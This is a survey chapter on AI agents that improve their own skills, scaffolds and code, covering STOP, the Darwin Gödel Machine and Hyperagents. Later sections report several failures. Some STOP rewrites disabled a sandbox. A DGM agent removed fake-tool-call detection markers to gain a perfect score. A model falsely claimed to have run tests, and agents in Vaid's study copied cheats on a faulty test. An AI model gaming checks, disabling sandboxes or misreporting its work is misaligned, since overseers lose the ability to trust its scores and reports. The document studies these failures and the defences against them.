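By the spring of 2026, people and companies had published about two million skills, according to a count in *SkillsBench* (2026), by Li, Liu and colleagues. An agent normally sees only the name and description of each installed skill, and opens the full instructions if the skill looks relevant. SkillsBench tests whether skills help agents, using 87 automatically graded tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. The human-written skills contain general expertise, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task.

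Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote instructions for that kind of problem, using Anthropic's guide to writing skills. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those instructions.

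| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with skills they wrote themselves than with none. In an earlier version of the benchmark, described in *SoK* (2026), the average loss was only 1.3 points, so the size of the effect depends on the set-up.

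Part of the explanation is that some agents never opened the skills they had been given. Li and colleagues read 12 attempts, picked for their extreme results, and found this in 10 of them. In another case, writing the skill used up effort that should have gone into the task. Some skills presented errors as fact. One included an instruction to treat a 3D scan as measured in millimetres, which made the resulting mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later decided to accept the millimetre interpretation too, so the test was partly at fault. The clearest success was also suspect, because the agent had written something close to an answer key for that one task. The experiment therefore doesn't separate agents' ability to write good instructions from whether they notice them afterwards.

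In *Skill∞* (2026), Tao, Wu and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, on 83 of the benchmark's tasks. The model still did no better with skills it had written in one go, passing 42.9% of the tasks compared with 45.5% with no skills. It did better with skills that had been revised through practice. In the researchers' system, an agent tries a skill on practice tasks that a program can score, reads the record of what went wrong and revises the skill, up to four times. A separate reviewer, which cannot see the first agent's reasoning, rejects revisions that make no real difference or that the agent never opens. With the revised skills, the model passed 60.7% of the tasks, compared with 56.4% with human-written skills.

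This is good evidence that agents can write useful skills, but it doesn't show that they write them better than people do. The people who wrote the human skills hadn't practised on scored tasks, and with the same feedback they might have done as well or better. Results also varied widely around the average. In mathematics, the agent's skills scored 92% and the human skills 40%, though on only five tasks. In cybersecurity, the agent's skills scored 51% and the human skills 69%. Tao and colleagues point out that their method works only where a program can score the results reliably. Most self-improving systems have the same restriction.

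### What a growing library adds

Writing one skill for one task is a limited test, because an agent used for months would also have to keep its skill library in order, repair skills that fail and find the right one for each task. *SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 11 models on 20 families of office tasks. Within each family, the agent started with an empty library, received feedback after every task and could then add, change or delete skills.

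Claude Opus 4.6 improved most, from 62.7% of tasks to 71.1%. GPT-5.3 Codex fell from 52.4% to 46.4%, even though it used saved skills on 85% of the tasks. Both models wrote about one skill per family, so the number of skills per family doesn't explain the difference. The fall was ten tasks out of 166 and could be partly chance, but it illustrates why *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, recommends measuring how often an agent uses its skills separately from how much they help.

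*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that maintained a skill library with agents that simply kept earlier tasks and feedback in the text the model reads. The agents worked through sequences of 100 tasks in fields such as law, finance and healthcare. Averaged over two models and three fields, both groups scored 0.57 out of 1, while agents that started fresh on each task scored 0.47. Experience helped, but turning it into skills added nothing on average. Skills did help more on tasks that required a fixed procedure or an exact output format.

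A skill library should have an advantage once an agent's history is too long to read, though finding the right skill then becomes harder. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own skills. It started with five basic skills and had 41 after learning on the GAIA questions, and 235 after learning on a broader set of academic questions. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents with a much larger public collection of 34,000 skills. It found that human-written skills helped less when agents had to choose which to load, and less still when irrelevant skills were mixed in.

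The most consistent benefit of a library may be that the agent needs less computation per request. *SkillDroid* (2026) describes an agent that saved its successful action sequences and replayed them when a similar request came in. Over 150 rounds, the average number of model calls per request fell from 9.2 to 4.2, while the success rate held steady and then rose to 91% in the last phase. An agent like this becomes more efficient with use, but only on the kinds of request it already handles.

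### Whether the libraries compound

A tool library compounds only if the agent builds later tools from earlier ones and finds the later ones faster. Voyager did build later programs from earlier ones. But most of the evidence suggests that agents don't find later tools faster, so their libraries look more like accumulation than compounding.

In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), the share of proposed skills that passed testing fell from round to round because existing skills already handled the most common failures. The system ran short of new skills worth adding before the library reached its limit of 50, and the skills it accepted late were harder to trigger at the right moment. *SkillFlow* (2026), a different project from the office-task benchmark of the same name, trained an agent that created about 63 skills in one run and settled on 11, with the same list at steps 195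 and 250.

The strongest evidence for compounding comes from *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a web agent that combines its skills into larger ones and regularly merges duplicates. Agents that merely added skills to a list stopped improving around the second round, while SCAFFOLD was still improving in the fifth. Merging kept its library to 181 skills instead of about 470, and raised the share of skills it reused from 21% to 64%. So the way an agent organises its library matters. However, each round also trained the model that drives the agent, and the better model could attempt harder tasks, which yielded better skills, so the gains came from the library and the training together. Improvement through five rounds also doesn't prove that k is above 1.

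Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, followed an agent over several rounds while keeping its model frozen. The agent controlled a simulated robot arm and could call the model at most 14 times per task. After each round, a language model rewrote the rules and facts that the agent read before acting, but the agent could not write new tools. The software kept a new version only if that version did better on separate tasks without being less safe. The starting version passed 42 of 99 attempts at kinds of task it had never practised, and five improvement runs each added between 18 and 42 passes. Most of the gain came with the first or second accepted revision, and then scores levelled off.

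The agent had mostly learned to fit more arm movements into each call to the model, and once it did that well there was little left to gain. The improvement also did not transfer to a different model, whose score dropped from 21 passes to 13 when it used one of the improved sets of rules.

Yang and Xu then tried to improve I directly by letting the system rewrite the instructions it followed when revising the rules. The first three rewrites all did slightly worse than the original because they filled up with advice about this particular arm. After the researchers banned such advice, the system produced a version that passed its own tests. They compared the old and new instructions in three fresh runs each, from the same starting point and with the same budget. The runs with the old instructions scored 42, 82 and 42, and those with the new ones scored 79, 84 and 66. With so few runs, the difference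 could easily be luck (p = 0.15). In one run with the new instructions, the gripper also touched the table twice, which counted as a safety failure.

Tao and colleagues report the clearest result of this kind. In their system the instructions for improving skills are themselves a skill, and the agent revised them by the same method it used on the others. Skills produced under the original instructions passed 55.9% of the tasks, and those produced under the revised instructions passed 60.7%. The main change was that the agent now counted a problem as fixed only if a new attempt made progress on it, whereas before it was enough for the revised skill to mention the problem. The agent therefore got better at improving skills, by about five points, with no change to the model. But this is a single comparison between a starting version and a finished one, so it doesn't show whether another revision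 would add as much.

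## The Self-Taught Optimizer: a program that improves itself

An earlier experiment, from October 2023, let a system revise its own method of improvement over several rounds. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then gave it its own source code to improve.

### The improver and its recursion

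The researchers call such a program an improver. It takes a program s, a scoring function u and a language model L, and returns a new version of the program:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

Ideally, the new program s′ scores much higher than the original s on the scoring function u. The first improver, or seed, is about 20 lines of Python. It puts the program and a description of the scoring function into a prompt, asks the model for several better versions, scores each one and returns the best.

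Since an improver is also a program, another improver can work on it, as long as there is a way to score the result. Zelikman and colleagues score an improver by the quality of the programs it produces. Its score, û(I), is the average of u(I(u, s, L)) over a set of practice tasks. Each round then applies the current improver to its own code:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

In the notation used earlier, X and I are now the same object, so any gain in X is also a change to the improver. The whole method fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

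```
seed(program, score, model):
    prompt   = program + description of score + "improve this"
    versions = several replies from model to prompt
    return the version with the highest score

score_improver(improver):
    for each practice task:
        result = improver(task's starting program, task's score, model)
        record the task's score for result
    return the average

improver = seed
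repeat T times:
    improver = improver(improver's own source code, score_improver, model)
```

In the first round, the seed sends its own code to GPT-4 and gets back several rewrites. One rewrite might prompt the model for cautious answers first and more adventurous ones later. The software scores each rewrite on the practice tasks. For each task, the rewrite calls GPT-4 to improve a simple starting program, and the software measures how well the improved program works. The rewrite with the best average becomes improver 1, which receives its own code in round 2. A round took about 3,000 calls to GPT-4 because every candidate improver makes its own calls.

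When GPT-4 rewrites an improver, the prompt describes the score as an average over some tasks but doesn't include the tasks. GPT-4 therefore can't add task-specific advice to the improver, and has to find a better general way of searching for programs.

However, the score measures only how well an improver works on ordinary programs. The researchers assume that an improver that does this well will also be good at rewriting itself. They also devised a score that includes self-improvement, based on flips of a weighted coin. On heads, the improver works on an ordinary task. On tails, it rewrites itself, and another flip determines what the new version does. The experiments used the simpler score, which takes less computation.

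### What happened with GPT-4

The practice task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Someone secretly picks some positions in a 10-bit string. The label of a string is 1 if it has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 otherwise. A program gets 100 labelled strings, a few of them mislabelled, and must label 20 new ones. Guessing gets about half of them right. The puzzle isn't very hard at this size, because a program can check all 1,024 possible sets of positions. But GPT-4 often failed to write a program that worked within the time limit. With the seed improver, its programs labelled 61% of the new strings correctly on average.

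Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop five times with GPT-4, and the average score on new puzzles rose over the first three rounds. Scores in individual runs sometimes fell, partly because GPT-4's replies vary and partly because an improver that is better at the puzzle may be worse at rewriting itself. For comparison, the researchers wrote an improver by hand that used all its permitted calls, each time starting from the best version so far. It scored 64%, about three points above the seed, without any recursion.

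The rewrites included many standard search methods from computer science. The most common was beam search, which keeps the best few versions and tries to improve each of them. GPT-4 also proposed genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate programs, and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse version early on to escape a dead end. Other rewrites improved a program one function at a time. Some of these ideas resembled scaffolds that researchers published only after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. GPT-4 worked out how to apply existing search methods to language model calls, though not always sensibly. Many of its genetic algorithms mutated programs by changing random characters, which nearly always breaks them.

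The researchers then tested one of the better improvers, from round 4, on five tasks they had not used to develop it.

| Task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the round-4 improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a string at a set distance from another | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a list of logical conditions (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
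| Splitting a network to cut the most links (maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

It beat the seed on all five, usually by a wide margin, so the improvement was not specific to the noisy puzzle.

The improver's code suggests that at least part of the gain comes from having three times as many versions to choose from. The seed requests one batch of versions from GPT-4, while the round-4 improver requests three, each at a different temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. The improver also has a line meant to adjust the temperatures according to the results, but the loop never uses the adjusted values. On these five tasks, Zelikman and colleagues compared the improver only with the seed, so the results don't show whether the gain came from a better search or a longer one. The same doubt applies to more recent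 work. *Dalek* (2026) cites a study in which automatic scaffold improvement did not consistently do better than simply spending more computation on each answer, when both had the same feedback and computing budget.

The changes also tended to get smaller. Across the runs, later rounds mostly refined ideas from earlier ones, for example by storing scores to avoid computing them twice. There were exceptions. Zelikman and colleagues published the code from a ten-round run. This code keeps the three best versions, switches between safe and adventurous requests, and stops early when it is making no progress, but the switching did not appear until round 7. Three rounds of average scores are too few to estimate k, though shrinking changes are what one would expect if k were below 1.

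### The same loop with weaker models

Zelikman and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral, an open-weight model. They used the same seed code, but this time the average score fell. Only three of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 (12%) gained 3% or more.

With the seed improver, GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on the noisy puzzle (65% against 61%), mainly because GPT-4 wrote more ambitious programs that ran out of time. One of them trained a neural network for a thousand passes over the data. But GPT-3.5 was much worse at improving the improver, and its starting score did not indicate this.

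GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them too simply or incorrectly. One of its improvers replaced random text in a program, with a small chance of changing each line. Short puzzle programs often still worked afterward, so the improver could get a decent score. The improver's own code was longer, so it was more likely to break when the next round ran the improver on itself. In other runs, GPT-3.5 wrote an improver that accidentally returned every program unchanged. Such an improver may get the best score when most alternatives make programs worse, but it also returns its own code unchanged, so the loop stops improving. Mixtral's score fell more slowly because most of its changes were small and harmless, such as better documentation.

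The score could fall more easily because the seed returns the best of the new versions without comparing them with the original. If every rewrite is worse than the current improver, the loop still adopts one. Keeping the original as a candidate would have prevented some of the decline, though it wouldn't have helped GPT-3.5 produce better rewrites. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a program that makes everything worse could just as well reproduce itself when applied to itself, and that only the choice of seed favours improvement.

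So k depends on the model as well as the loop. A loop that fails today may work unchanged with next year's model, which supports the earlier suggestion of running each new model in a basic loop. Three models and one puzzle are too few to show how strong a model has to be, but later experiments found a similar pattern. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) cites work by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it went along. This approach did better than more structured methods with a strong model but worse with a medium-strength one.

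The contrast is starker when a model edits its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model tools for changing their weights directly, without training, and tested them on mathematics problems. The smallest, with 2 billion weights, made no edit. The 4-billion model's edits reduced its score to zero in its own tests, and it withdrew them. The 9-billion model submitted an edit despite its test results, and its score fell from 47.5% to 0%. The 27-billion model withdrew a failing edit in its first session. In a second session, with settings that left time for more tests, it raised its score from 57.2% to 58.3%, and its best edit in a later series added 6.6 points. One thing the largest model did better was recognise and discard a bad change. These sessions weren't recursive in STOP's sense, because each one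 started from the original weights.

STOP never changes the model's weights, which Zelikman and colleagues call a fundamental limitation and the reason it is "not full recursive self-improvement." By round 4 the improver uses GPT-4 better, but the GPT-4 that writes round 5 is no better at programming than it was in round 1. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that a fixed model eventually limits how far such a loop can improve. In 2023, Zelikman and colleagues also doubted that STOP's scaffolds were better than those that experts wrote by hand.

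### The Gödel machine and the move from proof to testing

STOP can adopt a harmful change because it relies on a noisy score from a few tasks. Twenty years earlier, Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a design that rules this out by requiring a mathematical proof that a change is beneficial. The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

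A Gödel machine starts with ordinary software for interacting with its environment, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about its environment, and its utility, for instance the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The search program generates possible rewrites of the machine's software, together with attempted proofs about them. The machine makes a rewrite only when it has proved that doing so now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. The rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the search program.

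If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and may find an even better rewrite later. A proof that a rewrite is better than leaving the code alone therefore also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources. By this argument, the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one, whereas STOP has no such guarantee.

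The drawback is that the machine has to ignore useful rewrites if it can't prove they're useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of those could be about useful rewrites. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much about such cases either. A more practical problem is that a real machine has limited time and memory, so many proofs will be too long for it to find.

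For a program built around a language model, this difficulty is overwhelming. To prove that a new prompt helps, the program would have to derive how billions of weights will respond to it, averaged over tasks that nobody has fully described. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. It gives the example of a new testing tool, which sounds useful for a coding agent but may confuse it if the tool was designed for a different set-up. It is much easier to run the agent with the tool on some tasks and see whether it helps.

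Programs were already testing changes to themselves in the 1990s. Ren and colleagues describe a method from that decade, also Schmidhuber's, that undid a program's changes to itself unless rewards came in faster afterwards. But the programs of that period had to search through low-level code or raw weights, where very few changes help. A language model proposes changes that a programmer might try, so a loop can find a useful one after a few tests. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a workable Gödel machine was not feasible until strong language-model agents arrived, and that successors such as the Darwin Gödel Machine replaced proof with testing.

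A test can be wrong in ways that a valid proof can't. In an early version of STOP, some programs returned their answers in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring code gave them an accuracy of over 1,000%. When the researchers didn't enforce the limit on calls to the model, rewrites that ignored it scored higher, so the loop selected them.

The researchers also measured how often a model would remove a safety restriction. They added a setting that confined generated code to a sandbox, a restricted environment, and asked for 10,000 rewrites of the seed. Without running the rewrites, they searched the text for code that switched off or bypassed the sandbox, and found it in 0.42% of GPT-4's rewrites and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. When GPT-4's comments mentioned removing the sandbox, the stated reason was efficiency or something similar. Adding a warning not to change the setting didn't reduce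 the rate for either model.

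## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a coding agent that rewrites its own code

STOP improved a short search program and tested it on small puzzles. In May 2025, researchers from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI applied the same approach to a complete coding agent and tested it on real software bugs. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), is a successor to Schmidhuber's design but replaces proof with testing. "Darwin" refers to the growing population of agents that the system uses to create new ones.

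### How the loop works

The first agent is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a model whose weights stay fixed, in a deliberately basic scaffold. It has one tool for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The editing tool can only display or overwrite whole files.

1. The software picks a parent from the archive, which at first holds only the starting agent.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request, like those that programmers send each other.
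3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent, the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get a further 140.
5. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The software discards the rest.

The diagnosis is less autonomous than the system's name suggests. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available. They wrote its instructions by hand, and the agent could not change them. They also gave o1 the benchmark's official tests, which the agent does not have while it works on a task. A careless proposal from o1 could therefore have put answers into the agent's code, but the researchers read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

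The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. If α is an agent's score between 0 and 1, and n is its number of working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

w = s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))

| Score | Working children | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 |

An agent that scores 40% and has no children is therefore more likely to become a parent than one that scores 50% and has four. Weak agents keep a small chance of being chosen, in case one contains an idea that proves useful later.

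### What 80 rounds achieved

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of each problem and has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000 in model fees.

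The second benchmark, Polyglot, consists of smaller exercises in several programming languages. The agents used a cheaper model, o3-mini, to solve these tasks, but still used Claude to edit their own code. Their score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

The starting agent scored almost the same on both sets of Polyglot tasks, while the best agent scored seven points lower on the larger set. We would expect such a drop when the best agent is chosen as the top scorer out of many. If 80 equally good agents each had a 50% chance on every one of 50 tasks, the luckiest would typically score about 67%. The full benchmark removes most of that luck, so the real gain on Polyglot was nearer 16 points than 24. The gain was also repeatable, as three runs averaged 40.7% on the smaller set with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

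The improved code also worked with models that had played no part in the search, though how well depended on the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% on SWE-bench with the starting scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one, while o3-mini went from 23.0% to 33.0%. The scaffold that evolved on Polyglot added only about one point with either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot result seems to be weak evidence for that.

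The agents' improvements also carried over between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

### The edits, and what people had already built

Six changes to the code led from the starting agent to the best SWE-bench agent:

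- checking that a proposed fix isn't empty and changes more than the test files, and trying again if it fails this check
- viewing selected lines of a file
- replacing one piece of text in a file without overwriting the rest
- summarising the earlier conversation when it becomes too long for the model to read
- producing up to three fixes, testing each one and choosing the best
- showing the model its earlier fixes and their test results before it tries again

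These changes are all sensible, but none is new. Text editors have let people replace a phrase without retyping the document for about fifty years. The other changes mostly amount to checking the work and making several attempts, as many earlier scaffolds did.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* suggested that such systems could soon outperform ones designed by hand. On the same 200 tasks, the best open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked scored 51.0% with the same model, so the DGM had roughly caught up with it. However, Anthropic had already reported 49% for that model in October 2024, using a much simpler scaffold. This had a tool for running commands, a file editor that could replace text, and little else. Anthropic used similar scaffolds for its later models, which allows a rough comparison:

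| Model | DGM's starting agent | DGM's best agent | Anthropic's own simple scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 19.0% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | not tested | not tested | 77.2% |

The DGM's 30-point gain looks less impressive beside the right-hand column. The starting agent was unusually weak for its model, and the search mostly found ways to get the model to do what it could already do in a decent scaffold. Within a year, newer models had raised the score by another 28 points with hardly any scaffold. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic tested on all or nearly all of the benchmark's 500 tasks and the DGM was tested on 200. Zhang and colleagues also think SWE-bench is probably in the training data of many models, which could inflate the newer models' scores.

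The DGM found these improvements without a programmer, which no one had shown before on real software at this scale. Its search could also be useful for tasks where nobody has yet found a good scaffold. But the scores are no evidence that it went beyond what its model could already do.

### Did better coders become better at improving themselves?

The argument for calling the DGM recursive is that editing an agent's code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should get better at editing itself. The researchers tested this by removing parts of the system.

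| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the parent is always the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent makes every edit, the editor never improves, so this version has no recursion. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full DGM. The 11-point difference is the evidence that recursion helps. The improved editors also broke their own code less often. In the full DGM, 51% of the child agents could still edit code, compared with 33% without recursion.

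This is decent evidence, but the full DGM cost about $22,000 to run, compared with about $10,000 for the version with a fixed editor, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. On Polyglot, the ten-point difference is five tasks out of 50.

The archive mattered at least as much as the improving editor. Without it, a bad edit produced a worse agent, which then made the next edit, and the system barely improved. Always choosing the best agent so far, as the earlier Self-Improving Coding Agent does, was no better than using a fixed editor. The winning agent's history shows why, since two of its ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their own parents, and keeping only improvements would have ended the line at either point.

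An agent's score may also be a poor guide to how well it edits itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) studied systems of this kind and found that an agent's coding score often did not match how well its descendants performed. For instance, an agent that makes three attempts at every bug will score higher, but that may not help it design a better tool. An agent with a more precise file editor might gain little at first but find every later edit easier. In the DGM's run, the first agent with text replacement became the ancestor of many successful ones.

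Their alternative, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by the scores of all its descendants, a group called a clade in biology. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* uses these scores to estimate the agent's potential for further improvement. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew each agent's true potential could imitate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate that potential from the limited number of descendants it has created and tested.

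The finding weakens the central argument for the DGM, because the mismatch would not exist if coding ability and self-improving ability were the same. The two evidently overlap, since the improving editor did better than the fixed one, but a 10-point rise in a coding score does not imply a 10-point rise in the ability to produce further gains.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the DGM, the agent can rewrite its tools and workflow but not the procedure that decides what to improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is one program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The first meta agent receives little more than the location of the code and of earlier test results, and permission to change anything. The model stayed frozen, and the researchers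 still fixed the scoring and, in the main experiments, the method for choosing parents.

On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the original DGM, with their score rising from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The more interesting results come from tasks other than coding. These included predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing the reward function for training a simulated robot, which is the formula that scores the robot's performance.

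| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM that people adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

These are medians over five runs. The original DGM's instructions assumed a coding task, so they didn't work here until people rewrote them. Hyperagents needed no such rewriting, but their lead over the adapted DGM was not statistically significant. The rise from 0 to 0.710 on paper decisions overstates the improvement, because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5.

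The researchers then measured the meta agent's skill directly. They took hyperagents that had developed on papers and robots, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 attempts to build an agent for a new task, which was to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In the earlier notation, this holds I fixed and measures how much it can improve a new X.

The best grader the original meta agent produced had a median accuracy of 0 across runs. Meta agents from the adapted DGM also scored 0, while the evolved meta agents reached 0.63. Transferring only the meta agent, which makes the improvements, gave 0.62, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.10, so nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent.

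The hyperagents had written useful tools for themselves. One tracked scores across generations and calculated whether they were rising. Another stored notes on what had worked. In one note, a hyperagent recorded that a recent change had made its paper reviewer accept 94% of papers, and planned a correction.

This is some of the best evidence that a system can improve its own ability to improve. But the grader also started at zero because of its output format, so some of the 0.63 came from fixing the format. The advantage mostly disappeared over a longer run. After 200 rounds in which every part could keep changing, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Earlier experience sped up progress but did not clearly raise the final score. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating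 improvement.

Other successors have higher reported coding scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, and 78.3% for the system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). The Mendel result used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from April 2026, and the Huxley result used a different model, so the scores can't show which loop is better or how much either contributed.

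### When an agent improves only its score

All of these systems keep whatever scores well. In one experiment, the DGM found a way to score perfectly without solving the problem.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up tool calls when given a very long conversation. For example, it might report that it had run the tests and they had all passed, when it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to try to fix this. Their software added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool, and counted a tool call as fake if the model wrote those markers itself. An agent could score up to 2 points by avoiding fake calls and using real tools throughout.

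Over 150 rounds, one line of agents made real progress and reached a score of 1.67, partly by removing fake tool calls from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. Its code had stopped writing the markers used to detect fake calls, although the instructions said not to change them. The model still made fake calls, but they were undetectable because it had no markers to imitate.

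The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent, and they found this sort of cheating more common when they left the code visible. The edit looks like ordinary tidying, with a comment about switching to a structured format. The agent need not have intended to deceive anyone, because the loop makes many changes and keeps the ones that score well, whether they make a real improvement or break the detector.

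Researchers call this reward hacking, and selection makes it worse in a self-modifying system. Under the DGM's rule for choosing parents, a trick that raises an agent's score from 30% to 70% makes the agent about seven times as likely to be chosen, if its number of children stays the same. Its children then inherit the trick along with the rest of its code.

Cheating can also spread between agents that share no code. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program had to fail it. The rules prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

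When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a file of their teammates' programs, each labelled as accepted or rejected by the automatic tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Rejecting the cheats in the first place was safer but far from enough. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw one also cheated. The next agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test. The effect differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

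None of Vaid's agents rewrote their own scaffolds, so the study doesn't measure what would happen in a DGM. But a DGM's archive also contains earlier agents' work and a score that marks some of it as successful, and Hyperagents can read the whole archive and its test results before they make an edit. When agents were given a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Passing on brief notes seems safer than passing on the full history, at least for this kind of cheating, but a self-modifying agent also passes on its code.

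A loop that relies on an automatic score can therefore improve the agent only as long as a higher score means progress toward the real goal. Past that point, the agent will find more ways to raise the score without making that progress. Better coding ability doesn't remove the problem, because an agent that is better at fixing software is probably also better at finding weaknesses in the software that grades it.

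The simplest way to make a test independent is to keep the evidence out of the agent's reach. If software outside the agent had recorded its tool calls, deleting the markers would have achieved nothing. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which catch a program written to satisfy one visible test. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes AIDE², a system that applies this rule to self-modification by keeping a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

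A hidden test becomes less independent each time the loop uses it. Even if no agent sees the questions, repeatedly choosing the top scorer will favour agents that happen to suit those questions, much as happened with the 50 Polyglot tasks. A final measurement needs tasks that have played no part in the selection.

Another approach is to improve the evaluator along with the agent. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer that comments on each Polyglot solution before the full test. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) reports that the team considers the work preliminary. The full Polyglot test still provides a fixed standard, without which agents and reviewers could come to agree on bad work.

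Tests also miss problems that nobody thought to measure. In their robot experiments, Yang and Xu recorded seven occasions during held-out tasks when the arm touched the table, all with improved versions of the agent. The cause was a part of the gripper that sits 12 mm below the tip position the tools report. The agent could not learn this from its own measurements, and they concluded that the software controlling the arm should enforce the clearance, where the agent cannot edit it.

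## Changing the scaffold while the model stays the same

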